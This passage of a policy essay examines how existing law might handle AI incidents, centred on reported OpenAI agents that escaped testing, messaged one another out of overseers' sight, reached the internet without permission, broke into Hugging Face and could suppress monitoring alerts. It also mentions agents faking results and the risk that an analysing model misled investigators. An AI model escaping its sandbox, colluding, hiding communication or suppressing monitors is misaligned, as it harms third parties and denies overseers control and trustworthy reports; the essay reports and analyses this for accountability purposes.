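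People had warned of something like this much more concretely than the early writers on pricing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had examined the risk from agents inside four leading companies, including OpenAI. It concluded, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. By contrast, when Ezrachi and Stucke described the autonomous pricing machine in 2015, they had no example of one.

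OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble in late May, when an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much communication between the agents mattered. The company then resumed its tests. An employee later told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while", a remark quoted in a letter to the company that Capitol Releases (2026) published.

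So part of the evidence existed before the harm, as it had at RealPage, but it was inside the company and had not reached the people who needed it. A duty to report near-misses might have fixed this, if it had required someone at OpenAI to explain the May events to a person with the authority to stop the tests. More research by outsiders would not necessarily have done so.

#### An investigation by invitation

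Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the first detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The paper describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, for which the company did not pay them. They read or scanned about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

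OpenAI controlled the terms of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, except for the investigation's general scope and terms. The three investigators said, however, that they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, and they could not run the research model behind most of the activity.

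Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read by hand, so they analysed it with agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the intrusion. They noticed no specific case of the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them, partly because reading about agents that helped one another might have encouraged it to do the same. This is a practical version of the problem that worried Hammond and colleagues, since people were relying on one AI system to report honestly on the conduct of others.

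The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent, and they got far more from OpenAI than any economist has got from a vendor of petrol-pricing software. But a company that can choose the questions can leave out those most relevant to its liability. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry whose scope is limited by the manufacturer. Fortune (2026) concluded that an AI regulator should have the power to compel evidence. METR itself has asked for independent investigations in which outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, using a broad count that includes agents faking their results.

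State officials sought evidence by legal means. In early August 2026, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

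#### California's evidence

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the intrusion. The Justice Department sued RealPage 22 months after ProPublica's article.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models sometimes acted destructively or deceptively. He contrasts this with OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. He also cites OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

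That number is striking but hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. The term could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a hospital's records. Bonta complains that OpenAI would not give details of all the incidents, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications.

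OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

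The two sides seem to differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in its August account that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. If the case reaches discovery, internal messages should show which account is correct.

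The suit could make AI companies more careful about what they publish. Boone reports that Bonta also uses OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A company that looks for such problems and admits them gives prosecutors better evidence than one that does not look. Lawyers already advise companies to say as little as possible about the pricing software they use. Bonta would probably answer that the problem is OpenAI's misleading assurances, and that honest warnings would not have been enough without better safeguards. A legal duty to report incidents would weaken the incentive to keep quiet, because silence would also be illegal.

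#### The law that California used

Bonta sued under two general laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He argues that OpenAI's promises about safety deceived the public. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct harmful to a whole community or a large number of people. Since 1872, the state's Civil Code has allowed officials to have such a nuisance stopped.

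California did have a newer law written for advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in 2025 after his 2024 veto. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents. But as passed, the act counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face intrusion. The act also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The complaint's title page cites only the two older laws.

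Public nuisance may fit AI risks better than antitrust law or negligence, because a court can order a company to remove a danger before every possible victim has suffered a loss. But its limits are uncertain. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against lead paint companies in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021. OpenAI can also argue that it has repaired the test environment its agents escaped from. Bonta would then have to show that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous in general, which is harder for a judge to decide than whether a landlord shared rent data.

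Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much larger if it counted every misled customer separately. Unlike the rent suits, this one does not seek damages for people who lost money. The court-ordered changes would probably matter most.

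### The case for relying on existing law

The pricing story can also be read more reassuringly, as a case where existing law could handle a new technology. Judges applied Ohlhausen's test and a 1939 case about cinemas to shared pricing software, and the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage set detailed technical rules without a new statute. On this view, legislators writing a law on pricing algorithms in 2017 would have been guessing, while courts could wait for real facts and apply principles they already understood.

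Similarly, California's attorney general has told businesses that develop or use AI that they must comply with existing state laws, however fast the technology changes. His suit against OpenAI applies those laws. The 2025 act shows how a law written for AI can miss the first important case, because its definition of a critical incident tied loss of control to physical injury. The nuisance claim in the suit, by contrast, is broad enough to cover agents that break into computers.

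This reading is right that old laws are flexible, but it overstates the success of the pricing cases. No court has found that the landlords or the hotels broke the law, and New York and several cities still thought they needed special laws. Judges also had facts to consider only because a news organisation investigated and RealPage had boasted about its product.

The argument for relying on existing law to deal with AI is strongest if small failures come before large ones and people outside the company learn about them. The intrusion into Hugging Face was a failure of this sort, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July.
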